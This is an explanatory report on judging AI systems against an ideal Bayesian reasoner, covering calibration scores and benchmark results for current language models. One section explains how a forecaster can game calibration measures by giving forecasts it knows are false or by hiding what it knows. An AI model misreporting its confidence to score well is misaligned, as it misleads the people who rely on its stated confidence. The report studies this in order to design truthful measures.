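# Ideal-Reasoner Benchmarks for Calibration and Belief Formation in AI Systems

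## What does it mean to judge an AI system against an ideal reasoner?

An ideal reasoner is an imagined agent with unlimited memory and computation, whose beliefs obey the laws of probability and respond correctly to its evidence. In simple enough problems, people can work out by hand what this agent would believe, and researchers use the result to evaluate AI systems that give probabilities. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to predict text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model will give a probability that it will rain tomorrow, that a candidate will win an election, or that its own last answer was right. Comparing these probabilities with the ideal reasoner's is one way to find out how reliable they are.

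### Credences and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 in rain is 80% confident that it will rain. On the standard account, called Bayesian after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, an ideal reasoner's credences follow two rules.

The first rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls Probabilism, concerns credences at a single moment. It can be stated for a list of possibilities of which exactly one must be true. No credence may fall below 0, the credences in the possibilities must add up to 1, and the credence in any broader statement must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. Credences that meet these conditions are called coherent.

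The other rule, conditionalisation, governs learning. When evidence arrives, the reasoner sets its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This preserves their ratios, so if one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before the evidence, it still is afterwards. The credences before the evidence are called the prior, and those after it are called the posterior.

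Suppose a coin is either fair or biased, and a biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. Before any toss, the two possibilities are equally likely, so each has a prior of 0.5. The coin then lands heads three times in a row. How confident should the ideal reasoner be that it is biased?

The answer depends on the likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 with the biased coin and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 with the fair one. So before the tosses the reasoner had a credence of 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256 in "biased coin and three heads", and of 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 in "fair coin and three heads". Every other possibility included at least one tail, and the evidence has removed it. The two survivors sum to 0.3185, and dividing each by that total gives about 0.80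 for biased and 0.20 for fair. Bayes' rule does the same work in one line:

posterior = (prior × likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all the hypotheses)

Both priors are one half, so they cancel, and the posterior for the biased coin is 0.512 ÷ (0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80. The reasoner could also have updated after each toss, using each posterior as the prior for the next. Its credence in the biased coin would have risen from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.72 and then 0.80, and a tail on the fourth toss would have lowered it to 0.62.

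The puzzle comes with a stated prior, which most real questions lack. Probabilism and conditionalisation alone do not determine which prior a reasoner should start with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which roughly means spreading credence evenly unless there is a reason not to.

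### Getting a number out of the system

An experimenter can interpret several kinds of language model output as a credence. Any method of doing this is called elicitation, and three methods are common.

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask for a number. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model answers a question, then receives another message asking only for the probability that its guess is correct. A short program extracts the number from the reply.

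A second method uses the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. In the same study, the model is also asked whether its own answer is true or false. The elicited credence is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the credence is 0.75. Under this formula, the credences for "True" and "False" always sum to 1, so it would hide some of the incoherence that separate questions can expose.

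The remaining route is repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If 16 answers in 20 are "biased", the credence is 0.80. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. The method works even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private. Its weakness in the coin case is that a model that correctly calculated 0.80 and then named the more likely coin every time would appear certain.

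An ideal reasoner would show the same belief however it was measured, but *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the method can matter for real models. The study gave open-weight models a record of 64 coin tosses, then measured the token probability of heads on the next toss and the model's estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred. An ideal reasoner would derive both from one posterior. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, the token probability followed the proportion of heads in the record with a slope of 0.74, where 1 means that it follows fully. The estimate followed it only weakly in the three smallest models, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32, though the slope reached 0.97 in one larger model.

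Tests of confidence in answers to ordinary questions support the same conclusion. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence shifted with the format of the request. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence, meaning it better separated likely from unlikely answers, but it took about ten times as much computation. A result about "the model's credence" is therefore always a result about one way of measuring it. Until this report considers whether any of these numbers is a belief in a fuller sense, "belief" means only an elicited probability.

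### Three comparisons

Now imagine a system that has seen the three heads. Asked whether the coin is biased, it gives 0.95. Asked separately whether the coin is fair, it gives 0.15. (The numbers are made up for illustration. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that modern reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compute posteriors exactly when the experimenter supplies the prior and the likelihoods.)

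The system's two answers sum to 1.10, which is incoherent, because the coin must be either biased or fair and the two credences should therefore sum to 1. The traditional way to show the fault is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee it a loss. By its own credences, the system should pay 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin is biased, and 15 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is fair. It then pays $1.10 and collects exactly $1, whichever kind of coin it is. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts. Because a guaranteed profit doesn't depend on the outcome, the procedure works on events that have not happened yet.

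The experimenter next compares the system's answer with the computed one. The system gave 0.95 for the biased coin, which is 0.15 higher than the 0.80 given by Bayes' rule. To make this comparison, the experimenter must have fixed the prior and the likelihoods, because, as Filbry and colleagues stress, a rational posterior exists only relative to a prior. A system that began with a credence of 0.82 in the biased coin would be right to end at 0.95. But this system also gave 0.15 for the fair coin, which fits a starting credence of about 0.58 in the biased one, so no single prior yields both answers.

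Finally, the system can be judged against outcomes, although a single coin provides almost no evidence. If that coin turns out to be biased, 0.95 will seem a better estimate than 0.80. But among a thousand coins from the same source that each landed heads three times, about 804 would be biased, so claims the system made with 95% confidence would be true about 80% of the time. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the claims are true, so this system is poorly calibrated. The mismatch can be scored in several ways. Measuring calibration doesn't require computing the correct answer, so it can be used for elections and medical diagnoses, where nobody can write down the correct likelihoods. It does require a large number of cases whose outcomes somebody has checked.

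The three comparisons come apart easily, as a few variations on the coin game show.

| Answers after three heads | Coherent? | Calibrated? | Match the computed answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 biased, 0.15 fair | No, they sum to 1.10 | No | No |
| 0.95 biased, 0.05 fair | Yes | No | No |
| 0.50 for each, whatever the tosses | Yes | Yes, over all games | No |
| 0.80 biased, 0.20 fair, but only one coin in ten is really biased | Yes | No | Yes |

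The third system ignores every toss and always says 50%, but it is still calibrated because half of all the coins in the game are biased. The system in the last row updates correctly, but it starts from the experimenter's false statement that the two kinds of coin were equally likely. With one biased coin in ten, only about 31% of the coins that land heads three times are biased, so its 80% claims will mostly be false.

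Real models show splits like this too. In *Latent Coherence* (2026), seven frontier models gave probabilities over complete sets of alternatives, and for every model the median sum was within 0.02 of 1. The study also applied a harder test, the law of total probability, which requires a model's direct answer to match the answer implied by its own component probabilities. For the coin, the probability of a fourth head must be 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.5, or about 0.74. Some answers failed this test even though they came from models whose probabilities summed to almost exactly 1. Consistency also did little to improve accuracy. When the researchers replaced a model's direct answer with the implied one, the replacement was closer to the truth in fewer than half of the cases.

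### From the eye to the language model

The method is older than AI and began in the study of vision. Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect detector would sometimes miss a faint spot on a bright background. In the early 1940s, Rose and de Vries each calculated how bright the spot must be for the best possible detector to find it. This threshold rises with the square root of the background's brightness. Researchers on hearing developed the theory further in the 1950s. In *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research*, Geisler (2010) defines the ideal observer as a hypothetical device that performs optimally given the available information.

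The last clause of that definition matters most, since an optimal observer may still often be wrong. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which one of four buttons flashes red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets between two and fifteen presses before having to identify the 90% button. The best possible strategy succeeds in only 67.8% of games. People and the best language models tested succeeded in about 61%, which is fairly good given the limit of the available information, though it would look very poor against a standard of perfection.

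Comparison with the ideal also separates losses in inference from losses in choosing what to press, which a success rate alone would not do. For each player, the experimenters calculated how often the best possible inference from that player's own presses would have found the button. Any shortfall from that figure is a loss in inference, and the rest of the gap to the ideal's 67.8% is a loss in choosing what to press. Letting models reason at length reduced the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average and the loss from choosing presses by only 3.0.

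In the 1960s, psychologists drew coloured poker chips from bags of known composition and compared how people revised their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Bayesian cognitive science later extended the comparison to categorisation, language and everyday argument. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. They argue that predicting the next word well requires implicit inferences about the events the words describe, and that Bayesian models give the optimal solution to such problems. They add that the comparison is useful even for a system that is only roughly Bayesian, because its departures from the ideal show which parts of its behaviour need another explanation.

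### Measuring point or norm

An ideal reasoner can serve as a reference point for measuring a system's performance. In *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, Geisler (1989) responds to the criticism that ideal observers predict human performance poorly. He says they are models of the physical factors that limit human performance, not of the performance itself, so only an error in the physics or the calculation could refute them. A poor fit is still informative because it means that later stages of processing lose information. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) similarly used a Bayesian reference to study language models' errors about biased coins, which doesn't require assuming that the models ought to be Bayesian. They traced the errors mainly to the models' priors, and much less to faulty updating.

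Other work treats the ideal as a standard that the system should meet. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) calls Bayesian inference the "normatively correct" solution for tasks with hidden variables and few observations, and trains language models on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model so that they behave like one.

Treating an ideal reasoner as a norm, and not just as a reference point for measurement, requires an argument, and psychologists have disputed this step. Elqayam and Evans (2011) objected to what they called normativism, the habit of judging human thought by a formal system, because it encourages researchers to infer how people should reason from how they do, and vice versa. Hahn (2014) replies in *The Bayesian boom* that the case for Bayes has always rested on results that don't depend on how people behave. One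 is the Dutch book argument. Another, about accuracy, is that updating by Bayes' rule gives the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credences.

Hahn's defence supports the norm only to the extent that the task really is the inference the experimenter has in mind. (Whether a norm for an unlimited reasoner can bind a limited one is a further dispute, partly because the standard theory demands certainty of every logical truth.) In the coin case, the gap between 0.95 and 0.80 is a measurement, whatever one thinks about norms. Calling the 0.95 a mistake in reasoning also assumes that the model understood the question as the experimenter intended. A model whose training text was full of puzzles in which the suspicious coin turns out to be loaded might have started well above even odds. It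 would then have misread the question but updated correctly.

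## How is calibration measured, and what does the score leave out?

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a probability p happen a fraction p of the time, for every p that it uses. In symbols, with y = 1 when the event happens and y = 0 when it does not:

Pr(y = 1 | forecast = p) = p

For a language model, the event is usually that its own answer is correct. No real test is long enough to check the equation exactly, so researchers use scores that estimate how far a forecaster is from satisfying it.

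### Expected calibration error

The best-known score is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The experimenter sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence and finds, for each bin, the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event. ECE is the average gap, in which each bin counts in proportion to its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − frequency|

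Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Forecaster A says 50% every day. All of A's forecasts go into one bin, where the frequency of rain is also 50%, so A's ECE is 0. Forecaster B says 90% on 50 of the days, and it rains on 40 of them (80%). B says 10% on the other 50 days, and it rains on 10 of them (20%). In both bins, the forecast differs from the frequency of rain by 0.10, so B's ECE is 0.10.

Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. Two equally full bins with gaps of 0 and 0.20 have an ECE of 0.10 but a root-mean-square error of 0.14. For B, whose gaps are equal, both forms give 0.10. The choice matters little in the long run because one form shrinks to zero exactly when the other does, as Foster and Hart (2022) point out in *Calibeating*.

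The choice of bins matters more. If the experimenter put all of B's forecasts in a single bin, the average forecast and the frequency would both be 50%, and B's measured error would be 0, because the overconfidence about wet days cancels the overconfidence about dry ones. Very narrow bins can make good forecasts look miscalibrated. A bin that holds one forecast has a frequency of either 0 or 1, so a 70% forecast shows a gap of 0.30 or 0.70 even if 70% was exactly right. If A added a different tiny amount to each day's 50% forecast, and the experimenter gave every distinct forecast its own bin, A's ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.50.

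Experimenters commonly use either bins of equal width, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, or quantile bins, which each hold the same number of forecasts. In both cases they must choose the number of bins. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of an image classifier at different stages of training, using 5 bins and then 2,000. The better classifiers tended to have lower calibration error with one number of bins and higher calibration error with the other. A published ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the binning rule, and small differences between two models may reflect the rule more than the models.

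### The Brier score

A's perfect ECE is the more serious problem, since nobody planning a picnic would prefer A to B. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) also warns that a language model can look well calibrated by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, even though this gives no clue about which answers are wrong.

The Brier score does separate the two forecasters. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A is off by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. B is off by 0.1 on 80 days and by 0.9 on 20, which gives (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.17.

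The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest reports. Take a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain who considers reporting some other number q. By its own credence, the expected score is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21

The right-hand side is lowest when q is 0.7. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the weather and remains whatever the forecaster reports. Squaring is essential because if the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, and the forecaster would do best to claim that rain is certain.

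The Brier score splits into three parts, by a result that goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency, which is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. Despite the name, a higher reliability term means worse calibration. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between each bin's frequency and the base rate (the overall frequency). Uncertainty is the base rate × (1 − base rate), and depends only on the questions.

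The parts come from the squared error within each bin. If every forecast in a bin is f and the event happens with frequency r, the average squared error is (f − r)² + r(1 − r), which for B's 90% bin is 0.01 + 0.16. The first term is the bin's contribution to reliability. The second is the variation in outcomes within the bin, and its average over all bins equals uncertainty minus resolution. The split is exact when all the forecasts in each bin are the same.

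| Forecaster | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B: 90% or 10% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| B, relabelled 80% or 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The last row shows why poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix. Anyone with a record of B's forecasts can replace 90% with 80% and 10% with 20%, but relabelling can't help A, who put every day in the same bin. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports both faults in a comparison of ways to decide which of a small model's answers a person should review. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 but almost no resolution (0.012), whereas a classifier trained on its internal activations had an ECE of 0.22 and five times the resolution.

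*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that any proper scoring rule splits in a similar way, and that a forecaster whose squared calibration error goes to zero becomes calibrated under every bounded proper rule. But one perfectly calibrated forecaster can be more informative than another under the Brier score and less informative under a different proper rule. This matters in practice because every decision that relies on a forecast defines its own proper rule, whose penalty is the loss from acting on the forecast. Two users with different decisions to make can therefore reasonably disagree about which calibrated forecaster is better.

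An ideal reasoner would also have a sense of how firmly to hold each probability, which even a proper score does not measure. A forecaster who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and one who has never seen it may both say 50% for the next toss, and they will get the same score. In a blog post on calibration, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes results showing that no loss function can reward honest reports of this second layer of uncertainty as proper rules do for the probabilities themselves, partly because there is no observed outcome to compare it with. A test could still detect the difference by showing both forecasters a run of heads and asking again, but it would then be measuring updating rather than calibration.

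### Calibrated on which questions?

Suppose A's 100 days were 50 winter days, of which 40 were wet, and 50 summer days, of which 10 were wet. A's 50% forecasts were 30 percentage points too low for the winter days and 30 points too high for the summer days. A is therefore perfectly calibrated over all 100 days but badly calibrated in each season. Because calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster, a claim that a system "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the set.

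The same goes for the Brier score, because its uncertainty term changes with the base rate. When the event happens 90% of the time, a forecaster who always says 90% scores 0.09. That is much better than B's 0.17, and it requires no ability to tell one case from another. Differences in Brier scores between benchmarks of different difficulty therefore mostly reflect the benchmarks themselves.

Pooling several sets of questions can hide failures on the smaller ones. In the study by Alves and Vermeersch, 98.5% of the test answers came from SQuAD, a set of questions about given passages, and only 164 came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The trained classifier was clearly best at telling right answers from wrong ones in the pooled data, but on TruthfulQA alone it had no detectable advantage over asking the model to judge its own answer.

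Even on a single question, confidence can refer to two different events. Suppose a model that reasons at length solves a problem in five out of eight attempts. Before an attempt, its confidence that it will succeed should be about 62%. Once it has an answer, its confidence that this answer is correct should usually move towards 0 or 1. Finlay and colleagues train models to give both numbers. Both can be calibrated, though the second can have far more resolution.

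### Calibration without knowledge

A gets a perfect ECE only because A happens to know the base rate, but a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the weather, and ask whether some method would be calibrated no matter what the opponent did.

A forecaster with a fixed method always loses, because the opponent can work out each day's forecast, then make it rain if the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The average gap is therefore at least 0.50.

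Foster and Vohra proved that the forecaster can win by randomising. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and its whole history. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the opponent sees everything except the random draw. A simple procedure shows why hiding the draw is enough. The forecaster uses only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and keeps a tally for each. Suppose there have been three more wet days than there should have been among the 40% forecasts, and three fewer among the 50% forecasts. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

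If it rains, a 40% forecast makes its tally worse by 0.6, and a 50% forecast makes its tally better by 0.5. On average the total error grows by 0.05. If it stays dry, a 40% forecast improves its tally by 0.4 and a 50% forecast worsens its own by 0.5, so the total again grows by 0.05 on average. The opponent's choice of weather makes no difference. With forecasts one percentage point apart, the growth would be only 0.005 a day, so a fine enough grid makes the average error as small as the forecaster likes. Unless some tally is exactly zero, in which case the forecaster simply uses that forecast, a suitable pair of neighbours always exists, because it can't rain too rarely for a forecast of 0% or too often for one of 100%. (If the two tallies differ in size, the forecaster uses a weighted coin.)

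The procedure uses no meteorology. Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone can't identify an expert, and that the Brier score is the better test. An expert's skill lies in how they sort the days, which the Brier score measures as resolution. Foster and Hart also show that an expert can become calibrated without losing resolution. If B replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that received the same forecast, B's Brier score falls in the long run by the full calibration error. They prove this for any sequence of weather, including one chosen by an opponent.

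These procedures require each outcome to be known before the next forecast, so a language model that gets no feedback during a benchmark can't use them. It can still imitate A, which requires only a reasonable estimate of the model's average accuracy.

### The ideal reasoner's confidence in itself

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian is certain it will be calibrated. This is weaker than proving that an ideal reasoner, which uses all its evidence, will in fact be calibrated.

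Dawid's forecaster gives a probability of rain for each day, having seen the weather of every day before. A critic picks a test set of days using any rule that relies only on information available the day before. The rule might select days with forecasts near 30%, or days that follow rain. By the theorem, if the test set contains infinitely many days, the forecaster assigns probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of rain on those days shrinking to zero. Under the forecaster's own credences, the expected difference between each day's outcome and forecast is zero, whatever has happened so far. The differences therefore tend to cancel, and their running average goes to zero. Since the critic may choose any such rule, the forecaster is certain of being calibrated on each of these subgroups too, whereas A was miscalibrated on subgroups.

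Without feedback, a coherent forecaster can be certain of being poorly calibrated. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and a forecaster must give probabilities for a thousand tosses in advance. The coherent answer is 50% for each toss, yet the forecaster is certain that the frequency of heads will be 0 or 1. A model answering a benchmark in one pass similarly gets no feedback between questions, so poor calibration there does not by itself show incoherence.

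The theorem also concerns only what the forecaster expects. Whether its forecasts will actually be calibrated depends on its prior. Dawid notes that they will end up calibrated if the weather follows a law from a family that the prior gives weight to, and enough data can identify that law. A forecaster whose prior leaves out the true law has no such guarantee, but is just as confident that it will be calibrated.

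Dawid found this disturbing. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one would admit the possibility. A coherent one gives it probability zero, and no amount of evidence can raise that probability. Nor can it correct itself as B could, because replacing a considered 90% with 80% means having two credences in the same event. Dawid therefore doubted that coherence is always the right standard. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the certainty is not unreasonable, because it concerns only what the forecaster will have learned in the infinitely distant future. No finite record can contradict it. Kadane added that a complete prior already specifies how to respond to every possible record, which is also why no human could write one down.

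Dawid had wondered whether a forecaster could avoid miscalibration by using a coherent prior that accounts for the forecaster's own record. Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists. The opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% can make any fixed method miscalibrated, including any Bayesian one. Mark Schervish then showed that each forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many weather sequences. Dawid answered that these sequences must still be rare in some sense, since the Bayesian forecasters give them probability zero.

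Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, argues that, in another standard sense, failures of calibration are not rare. Imagine two players who take turns extending a record of wet and dry days, each adding as many days as they like. The second player wants the forecaster to fail. On each turn, she adds a wet day whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and a dry day otherwise, until the forecaster's average error is large. However many days the first player adds to reduce the error, she can make it large again on her next turn, so the forecaster never settles into calibration on the finished sequence. Topologists call a set of sequences "typical" if the second player can always steer the game into it. Every forecaster therefore fails on typical sequences, even though every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated.

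Belot considers this certainty about calibration a fault in the theory, because it makes rationality require confidence in an outcome that is rare among the possibilities. Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, extends the complaint to theorems under which Bayesians become certain of the truth as evidence accumulates.

Replies to Belot dispute different steps of the argument. Huttegger argues that convergence is a minimum requirement for learning from experience when the hypothesis is about the observations themselves. In the limit every observation has been made, so a reasoner that expected to still be wrong would be expecting to ignore its evidence. Huttegger also doubts that topology is a good guide to what a reasoner should expect, and coin tossing supports this doubt. In endless tosses of a fair coin, the sequences in which the frequency of heads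 settles at one half have probability 1 but are topologically rare, so someone who trusted topology over probability would have to expect the frequency not to settle there. *Pride and Probability*, a later paper, identifies several classes of problem in which Bayesian success is topologically typical, but also shows that every sufficiently complex class contains problems in which it is not.

Other Bayesians avoid this problem by weakening the axioms. The usual proofs assume countable additivity, which says that when infinitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. A Bayesian who requires this only for finite collections can be coherent and still doubt that their opinions will reach the truth. It isn't yet clear how much of the certainty about convergence remains under this weaker assumption. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian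 Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) refuted a 2021 theorem that purported to give the exact conditions under which a strong form of convergence survives.

Belot's objection is less serious for testing AI systems than it sounds, because a tester can use the ideal reasoner as a standard of comparison without sharing its confidence in itself. Belot also grants that working statisticians have no special problem here. But the theorem doesn't guarantee calibration, since a system that updates perfectly from a wrong prior can still fail a calibration test.

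### Scores that reward a false report

Because real tests are finite, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will see frequencies that differ from them by chance. Expected calibration error (ECE) counts these differences as error. The amount it counts depends on how the cases are binned, which depends on the probabilities the forecaster reports.

Suppose the chance of rain is 80% on 50 days and 20% on another 50, and a forecaster knows which are which. Honest reports create two bins of 50 days, where luck alone produces an average gap of about 0.045 between the forecast and the observed frequency of rain. If the forecaster says 50% every day, all 100 days fall into one bin and the average gap is only about 0.032. The forecaster therefore gets a better expected ECE by hiding what it knows, though its expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25.

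Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that under the standard calibration measures, replacing all of a forecaster's reports with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes, and often reduces it. Developers who adjust a model to minimise its ECE may therefore push it towards the same uninformative reports, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone.

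A forecaster can cheat more thoroughly when outcomes arrive one at a time. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes days that come in threes: the first is wet or dry at random, the second is always dry, and the third is always wet. Honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over many rounds, the honest 50% forecasts will be slightly off by chance. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day. If it rains, the forecaster says 50% again on the second day, knowing that day will be dry. If it doesn't rain, the forecaster says 50% on the third day, knowing that day will be wet. Exactly half of the 50% forecasts are then followed by rain, so the strategic forecaster's ECE is zero even though it gave forecasts it knew were wrong. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) examines measures based on the losses from bad decisions,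 and finds that forecasters have another incentive to misreport, as a hedge against future bad luck.

Honest forecasts get the best expected Brier score, but the score doesn't measure calibration alone. A perfect forecaster of fair coins scores 0.25 however many coins are flipped. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore want a calibration measure to have three properties. It should be truthful, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score. It should also be complete, meaning that a calibrated forecaster's error goes to zero as the test gets longer, and sound, meaning that a miscalibrated forecaster's error does not.

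Hartline and colleagues found the first measure that satisfies all three exactly, the averaged two-bin calibration error, for tests in which every forecast is made before any outcome is known and the outcomes are independent. For each possible cutting point, the measure splits the scale from 0 to 1 into two bins, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each bin, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the results over all cutting points.

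Unlike the usual squared error, the measure does not divide each bin's squared total by the size of the bin. With that division, merging small bins into a large one reduces the penalty for luck. Without it, the expected penalty for luck is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the cases, because the variances of independent events add. This sum is the same however the forecasts are binned, so a forecaster gains nothing by changing bins.

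In the rain example, honest forecasts of 80% and 20% have an expected error of 0.0016 on this measure, the same as a constant forecast of 50%. B's forecasts of 90% and 10% have an expected error of 0.0056. The honest forecaster no longer scores worse than the ignorant one, but on this fixed set of days it doesn't score better either. A truthful calibration measure removes the penalty for being informative, but the user still needs the Brier score, or its resolution term, to measure how informative a forecaster is.

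Lu and colleagues extended the approach to questions with many possible answers, where there is another way to cheat. A system that chooses both its answer and its confidence can be perfectly calibrated by choosing wrong answers and giving them 0% confidence. To correct for this, Lu and colleagues add a small penalty for wrong answers. Finlay and colleagues keep a reward for accuracy in their training for the same reason. With the corrected measure, the ranking of the image classifiers changed much less between 5 and 2,000 bins.

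Honesty is harder to encourage when forecasts are made in sequence, because a forecaster can distort later forecasts to balance earlier errors. Haghtalab and colleagues score a random selection of the days, so that the forecaster can't tell which errors need balancing. Under their measure, honest forecasting comes within a constant factor of the best possible score. Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, have since proved that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten outcomes that are certain to be heads. About once in a thousand times, all ten tosses land tails, leaving an honest forecaster with ten 50% forecasts and no heads. If it kept saying 50% for the ten certain heads, its record would look perfectly calibrated. Any measure that can recognise calibration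 must sometimes reward this kind of dishonesty, but the reward can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues start from an existing calibration measure, subtract an allowance for luck and add a small multiple of the Brier score. Honest forecasting then comes within a factor of the best possible score that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the test gets longer.

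## How well calibrated are current AI systems?

The best language models tested in 2026 are fairly well calibrated about answers they have just given, but far too confident about hard tasks they have not yet started. Weaker models tend to be overconfident about both. Most of the evidence concerns stated confidence, because the companies that run the leading models rarely share token probabilities with outsiders.

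### Confidence in an answer

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in their answers to 200 new multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept the questions private so that no model could have learned the answers in training. A quarter of the questions were spatial puzzles, a quarter were calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer, and a quarter asked for exact words from well-known books. The rest asked for facts that only someone who had been present could know, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the whole set three times, choosing one of four options and giving the probability that its choice was right. A human volunteer took the test once, with internet access and one minute per question.

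The table gives some of the results. The last column shows the Brier score each system would have received if it had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
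| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better calibrated. On a smoothed version of ECE, which doesn't depend on bin boundaries, Claude scored 0.059 and Gemini 0.115. Their Brier scores, however, are the same to three decimal places, and the difference in standard ECE is no larger than Gemini's variation from run to run.

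Both models beat the human volunteer's Brier score, mainly by answering more questions correctly, but the 0.002 margin means little with one volunteer and 200 questions. The volunteer was better at judging which of their answers were right. Their confidence ratings halved the Brier score they would have received by giving every answer the same confidence, compared with reductions of 43% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

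Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. They were Claude Opus 4.1 (0.191), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.213), Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.227), Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is a harsh comparison, because it is fairly easy to predict the results of someone who is right only a quarter of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 roughly matched its own constant-confidence score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did badly on both comparisons. Its stated confidence was nearly always either near 25% or above 80%, and had little to do with whether the answer was right.

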